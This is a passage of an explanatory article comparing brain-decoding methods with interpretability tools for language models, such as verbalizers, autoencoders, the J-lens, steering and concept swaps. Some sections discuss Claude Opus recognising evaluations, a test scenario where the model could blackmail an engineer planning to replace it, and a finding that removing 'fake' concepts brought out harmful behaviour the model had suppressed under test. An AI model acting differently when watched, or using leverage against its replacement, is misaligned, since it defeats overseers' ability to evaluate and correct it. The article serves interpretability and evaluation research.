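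Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with ordinary use. Of 50 coding transcripts from within Anthropic, 2 counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing tests. They treated this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. But 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a rate just above 5 per cent on one evaluation is weak evidence of a difference from ordinary use.

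They next changed the activations directly. While Opus responded, they added or subtracted the average difference between its activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and for a matched prompt. Adding the difference raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness, even on tests of general knowledge and science where Opus never mentioned being tested.

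Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. One exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

The first and third comparisons share a weakness because they change the text, and the verbalizer may be able to recover enough of the text from an activation to recognise a test on its own. Some descriptions of coding tasks even named the benchmark. A text-only baseline would probably also rate the rewritten prompts as less like tests.

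Changing the activations avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added the difference at every layer, including the one that the verbalizer reads, so an accurate verbalizer should mention testing more often whether or not Opus has come to believe that it is in a test. The steering result is good evidence that the verbalizer can detect a representation of testing, but weaker evidence that this representation amounts to a belief.

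The measure also missed awareness that Opus expressed openly. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The autoencoder indicated that Opus suspected a test less often than Opus said so in writing. Sampling explains part of this gap. If the relevant passage takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. But descriptions of tokens right next to such passages didn't mention a test either, so taking more samples might not solve the problem.

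### Arithmetic without written steps

Arithmetic is easier to check because a researcher can work out the steps. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested autoencoders on about 900 competition problems for school students. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning before the first token of the answer had to happen in a single forward pass (one run through the layers). Researchers examined the description of the activation just before the answer.

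For example, one problem asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which is 14/7 = 2. The description for Gemma 3 27B included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer. Most descriptions were much less clear. The table shows results for the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 45 correctly.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
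|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that led to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The difference between right and wrong answers could mean that the models did little coherent reasoning when they failed. Or the verbalizer may have recovered the problem from the activation and worked out plausible steps itself, which would usually lead to the right answer. To test how much the problem alone could explain, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements without seeing any activations. The reconstructor recovered the activation as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the real one, but it usually did worse with a single invented description.

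An activation oracle for Qwen3 8B, given activations from the text of a problem, reliably wrote convincing solutions that led to the correct answer. It did this about as often when Qwen itself had got the answer badly wrong, and in those cases the solutions can't have described how Qwen reached its answer.

Wrong answers are therefore especially useful for testing a verbalizer, as trials in which patients followed the wrong speaker were for testing an attention decoder. A verbalizer that solves the problem itself will tend to give the correct steps, while one that reads the target's reasoning should sometimes reveal the mistake. Among 763 wrong answers from Gemma, only two descriptions gave reasonable grounds to believe that a particular mistake had caused the answer.

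One of those problems asked for the smallest whole number n for which neither 2ⁿ − 1 nor 2ⁿ + 1 is prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which resemble primes in some tests, and 561 is the smallest of them. This would explain the answer, but Claude Opus easily guessed this wrong answer without the description.

Even with arithmetic, we don't always know a model's hidden steps. An octagon has 8 × 5 / 2 = 20 diagonals, but a model may recall the number 20 without calculating it. A description that leaves out the formula could then be more accurate about what the model did than one that includes it.

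Changing the numbers in a problem helps distinguish these possibilities. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of words. They looked for numbers in these vectors and for calculations that could connect them. They then changed the input numbers and checked whether the decoded results changed as the calculation predicted. For instance, if a vector seems to contain 3 × 4 = 12, replacing the 4 with a 6 should turn the 12 into 18.

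This check suits Dilgren and Wiegreffe's simple readout, which scores words directly from a vector, but a verbalizer that recovers the new problem could calculate 18 itself. The autoencoders also handled small changes poorly. When the researchers varied the price in a problem about soup cans, all three autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant guess of the average activation for those variants. Gemma's still detected some effect of the price, but Qwen2.5's did not.

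### From a correct direction to a calibrated measure

Of these approaches, only prompted targets give a straightforward measure of accuracy, provided that participants follow the instruction and the decoder isn't picking up the cue itself. That accuracy may not carry over to spontaneous thoughts. Tasks such as counting or arithmetic come closer to these because nobody tells the participant or model which words to think, but the researcher has to assume how the participant or model does the task. That assumption is safer when control tasks and changes to the input give the predicted results.

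Facts about a text's author raise a similar issue. If a description in Bazzani and Mossing's test doesn't reveal the writer's native language, the verbalizer may have missed it or the model may never have inferred it.

Manipulations work when nobody knows the correct answer, but they mainly test whether a measure moves in the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean Opus believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. The rate also depends on how many tokens they sample. Suppose each token's description has a 0.45 per cent chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. The share of transcripts that count as aware is

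1 − (1 − 0.0045)ⁿ

where n is the number of tokens sampled. This gives 4 per cent for 10 tokens, 20 per cent for 50 and 59 per cent for 200, although nothing about the model has changed. Comparisons between conditions are still meaningful if every transcript has the same number of samples.

To calibrate the measure, researchers would need cases in which they know what the model believes. They could tell the model in each conversation whether it is a test or real, then ask a question whose answer depends on which it is. A model that answers correctly has at least used the information. If the model treated 90 of 100 high-scoring conversations as tests, a high score in that setting would mean a 90 per cent chance that the model was treating the conversation as a test. The figure would be lower where tests are rarer, and it might not apply at all when the model comes to suspect a test without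 being told.

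## Testing whether the decoded information is used

Accurate decoding does not show whether a system uses the decoded information. Suppose a probe can always detect from a model's activations that the user is a teenager. The model may be adjusting its wording to suit a teenager, or it may represent the user's age without using it. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases, so a developer who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer needs other evidence.

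### Patterns that don't track behaviour

To test whether the brain uses decoded information, neuroscientists first looked at people's mistakes. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people who were judging the category of a shape. They could decode the category from both early visual cortex and the object-selective lateral occipital complex, but the pattern was stronger for correct answers than for mistakes only in the lateral occipital complex. They concluded that the brain uses only some decodable patterns to perform a task.

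de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, explain how a decoder can succeed on a pattern that the brain doesn't use. A decoder can combine voxels from the whole of V1, but a neuron in V2, the next stage, receives input from only a small part of it. Researchers could even reconstruct an orderly map of the visual field from the V1 of a brain-damaged patient who was severely impaired at judging where objects were relative to one another. The map was informative to the researchers, but the patient apparently couldn't use it for those judgements.

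The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the 2007 experiment. The patterns in early visual cortex may still matter, because later areas could transform them into the patterns that track behaviour. A lapse of attention could also weaken the pattern in the lateral occipital complex and separately cause a mistake.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argue that restricting decoders to linear rules doesn't solve the problem, because a linear decoder will still pick up any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

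Decoding accuracy is a poor guide to which region represents something. In one fMRI study of visual motion, decoding accuracy was 86 per cent in V1 but only 65 per cent in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to particular directions, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. In macaques, fMRI decoders failed to identify individual faces from areas where single neurons strongly represent identity.

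### Seven models and one set of scans

A decoder's success also doesn't show what task the brain is performing. *Does the brain represent words?* (Gauthier and Ivanova, 2018) used fMRI scans of people reading 384 sentences to predict how seven language systems represented each sentence. The simplest was GloVe, the set of fixed word vectors described earlier. The others were neural networks trained on tasks such as translating sentences, matching captions to pictures and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

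For each scan, the researchers ranked all 384 sentences by how closely each sentence's representation matched the prediction. Guessing would put the correct sentence at about rank 192 on average. Six of the seven systems did better, and the best reached about 100. The top four, which included GloVe, didn't differ significantly from one another.

The participants were only reading, so decoding a translation network's representations from their brain activity doesn't mean they were translating. The top four systems' representations were also fairly easy to predict from one another, so the decoders may have relied on something the systems shared. Gauthier and Ivanova recommend testing models that specify both the task and the mechanism that uses the representation, and using encoders as well as decoders.

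### Linking decoding to behaviour trial by trial

One reply to these criticisms is that decoding is better evidence when it predicts what a person does. Ritchie and colleagues agree, but they don't think a correlation with behaviour is enough. Information in a region may correlate with a person's response even if other areas must transform it before they can use it.

They prefer tests based on a model of how people decide. For example, a decoder might sort pictures into animals and objects, with its boundary at a score of zero. If the brain decides in a similar way, a person should respond faster on a trial that scores +3 than on one that scores +0.5, because +3 is farther from the boundary. Carlson and Ritchie found this relationship with both fMRI and magnetoencephalography.

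Checking whether the decoder's scores correlate with reaction times is a more demanding test than measuring its accuracy, because the researchers didn't train it to predict reaction times. But the correlation doesn't show that the brain uses the decoded information, since a clear picture could produce both a high score in one region and a fast response that depends on another. Ritchie and colleagues describe the approach as promising but don't claim that the results prove what the brain represents.

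The same test would be easy to run on a language model by checking whether a probe's score predicts the model's confidence in its answer. The test would have the same weakness, since a clearly worded prompt could raise both the score and the confidence.

### Why weights are not a map

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) explains why the inputs a decoder weights most heavily can also mislead badly about where the information is. Relying on them could be a serious mistake for a surgeon who needs to know which tissue supports a function before removing any.

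Suppose channel 1 records a signal plus noise, and channel 2 records only the same noise:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The best decoder has weights of (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the channels read 4 and 3, and the decoder correctly gives 1. The weights are equally large, even though channel 2 contains no signal and the decoder uses it only to cancel the noise.

To find out where the signal is, the researcher can convert the weights into a pattern:

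a = Σw / var(f)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, w is the list of weights and var(f) is the variance of the decoder's output. Each number in the pattern is the average change in one input when the output rises by one. Suppose the signal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and the two are independent. Channel 1 then has a variance of 5, channel 2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. This gives

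Σw = (5 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The output's variance is 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), which correctly places the signal only in channel 1. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this conversion to estimate which brain areas contributed to its decoders.

Haufe and colleagues wrote about brain recordings, but the distinction also matters for language models. A researcher should use the weights to read an activation, because they remove the noise. But the weights may be the wrong direction for steering a model, which means changing its activations to alter its behaviour. Adding the weights (1, −1) to the activation (4, 3) gives (5, 2), which raises the probe's output from 1 to 3. It also lowers channel 2, which a real change in the signal would not affect. Adding the pattern (1, 0) instead gives (5, 3), as if the signal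 had increased by 1.

In a language model, the noise that a probe filters out is usually other content. If channel 2 represents how formal the text is, steering along the weights could also make the model's writing less formal. A common way to avoid this is to steer with the difference between the average activations for two categories. For a linear probe fitted by least squares, that difference points in the same direction as the pattern. The steering experiment on evaluation awareness used such a difference.

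A pattern still doesn't show what the system uses. A third channel containing a copy of the signal would have a large value in the pattern even if no later stage used it.

### Swapping one concept for another

The most direct way to find out whether a system uses some content is to change that content and see what happens. De-Wit and colleagues describe an experiment that used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disturbs brain activity through the skull. Stimulating the same area at a higher frequency made people respond more to a picture's details, while a lower frequency made them respond more to its overall shape. But most such stimulation disrupts everything an area is doing, so it can't show which aspect of the activity carries the information.

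In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made much more specific changes to a language model by swapping concepts with the J-lens, which assigns each word a direction in activation space. Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 5), where the first number measures "soccer" and the second "rugby". Swapping the two gives (1, 3, 5) and leaves everything else unchanged. Real lens directions overlap, so the actual calculation has to separate their contributions first. When the researchers made this swap in the test where Sonnet 4.5 thinks of a sport, the model answered "Rugby" instead of "Soccer".

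This shows that the lens directions affect the answer, but other directions might work just as well. To test this, the researchers made a vector for each concept. They took the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the closest match they could build by adding up 16 lens directions with positive weights, and the remainder. They use "J-space" to mean the set of vectors that a few lens directions can produce in this way.

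The J-space part contained a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance. But swapping that part put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped. Swapping the lens directions themselves worked on 88 per cent of trials.

The remainder might have had its small effect by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap while clamping the relevant lens coordinates (holding them at their values from an unmodified run), and the remainder's effect fell to zero.

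Two facts limit what can be concluded from the contrast between 59 and 5 per cent. First, the researchers rescaled the two parts to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5 per cent of the vector's variance and only about a quarter of its length, so rescaling made it almost four times as large relative to the remainder as it naturally is. The result therefore shows that the J-space directions are unusually effective for their size, not that they account for most of the concept's normal effect. Second, the result is partly expected, because the lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say a word, and the test measured which word the model said.

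### Changing a step the model never writes

A swap is more informative when the changed concept isn't the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, but it writes only the number. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

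The researchers then split the representation of each of these intermediate concepts into two parts, as before. This time they built each representation from prompts that implied the concept in different ways, and used 25 lens directions for the J-space part.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of 90 prompts on which the answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
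| The J-space part (about 10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

This is better evidence that the model uses the J-space in its reasoning. The remainder had a substantial effect at first, but most of that effect disappeared when the concept couldn't re-enter the J-space.

The "spider" direction might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer without affecting any reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by comparing the layers at which different swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

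The same exchange of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens readout before the swap, especially number words. The model may represent those concepts in other directions, so a failed swap isn't good evidence that it doesn't use them.

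### Content that is readable but unused

The clearest example of information that can be decoded without being used comes from the eight passages in various languages. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readout whatever the task. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped that name for another language's.

For a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the language as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence appeared in the text. A monitor could therefore identify the language correctly every time from "Spanish" in the readout, even though that word wasn't guiding what the model wrote.

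The researchers made the swap only on the tokens of the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage. The experiment shows that the model didn't need the altered representation to continue the text, but it doesn't rule out that the model uses the language's name somewhere.

A broader test removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero, but the model still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. These results suggest that written steps can partly replace the J-space, and that a J-space monitor could miss behaviour that has become automatic. Gurnee and colleagues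 don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough for safety.

### Steering a rhyme by editing its description

Researchers can also test a description of an activation by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Their autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme.

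They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The autoencoder's reconstructor then converted both versions back into activations. The difference between them, Δ, gave a direction to add to the model's actual activation h:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. Using the difference cancels any reconstruction error common to both versions.

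With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some successes were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

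The result shows that editing the description can change the output predictably. It is weaker evidence that the original description correctly identified the model's plan, because a strong push towards "mouse" might produce that word even if the model had planned nothing. Applying the same push to a line that isn't expected to end in "rabbit" would help distinguish these explanations.

Gurnee and colleagues' own rhyme test is more informative about planning because it also changed a word before the rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed a line's ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light". "Morning" fits "light", so the model seems to have used the upcoming rhyme to select the word before it.

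### When an intervention misleads

A stronger intervention can succeed more often but may reveal less about how the model normally works, because it moves activations further from anything the model would compute on its own. In the swaps across 16 types of question, doubling the strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. A useful control is an equally large push in an unrelated direction. If that has the same effect, the original intervention may simply have disrupted the model.

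Lens directions are also approximate. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, argues that errors in these directions probably matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing a lens direction removes only part of the concept. Intervening more strongly to remove the rest also causes a larger change along the part of the direction that is wrong.

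Interventions are also harder to interpret in long responses, because what a model writes can affect what it does next. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out harmful behaviour in a safety test, which suggests that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test. The reviewer points out that the removal may also have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was fake, and that this may have changed its later behaviour. The reviewer still expects some real effect, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations well.

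### The replication on Qwen

The reviewer found the evidence for a shared store of intermediate concepts convincing, and worked with two colleagues to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens computed from 25 text samples instead of a thousand. They consider the replication successful overall, but individual results varied considerably.

| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
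| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions leaves a simpler explanation open. A model might represent Paris as a general "France" direction plus a "capital city" direction, without first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Changing "France" would then change the answer directly. The difference in timing between swaps is evidence against this in Claude, but the Qwen results don't rule it out. The reviewer thinks the questions may have been too easy. The rhyme and arithmetic failures could reflect mistakes by the researchers or the limits of a weaker model, so they don't refute the results on Claude, but they leave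 Claude's rhyme and arithmetic results without independent support.

The reviewer expects the J-lens to help auditors come up with explanations for a model's behaviour, but also to produce many false positives, and would like someone to measure how often it does. If the lens suggested that a model recognised a test but nothing in the model's writing did, the reviewer would become only moderately more confident that the model had recognised it.
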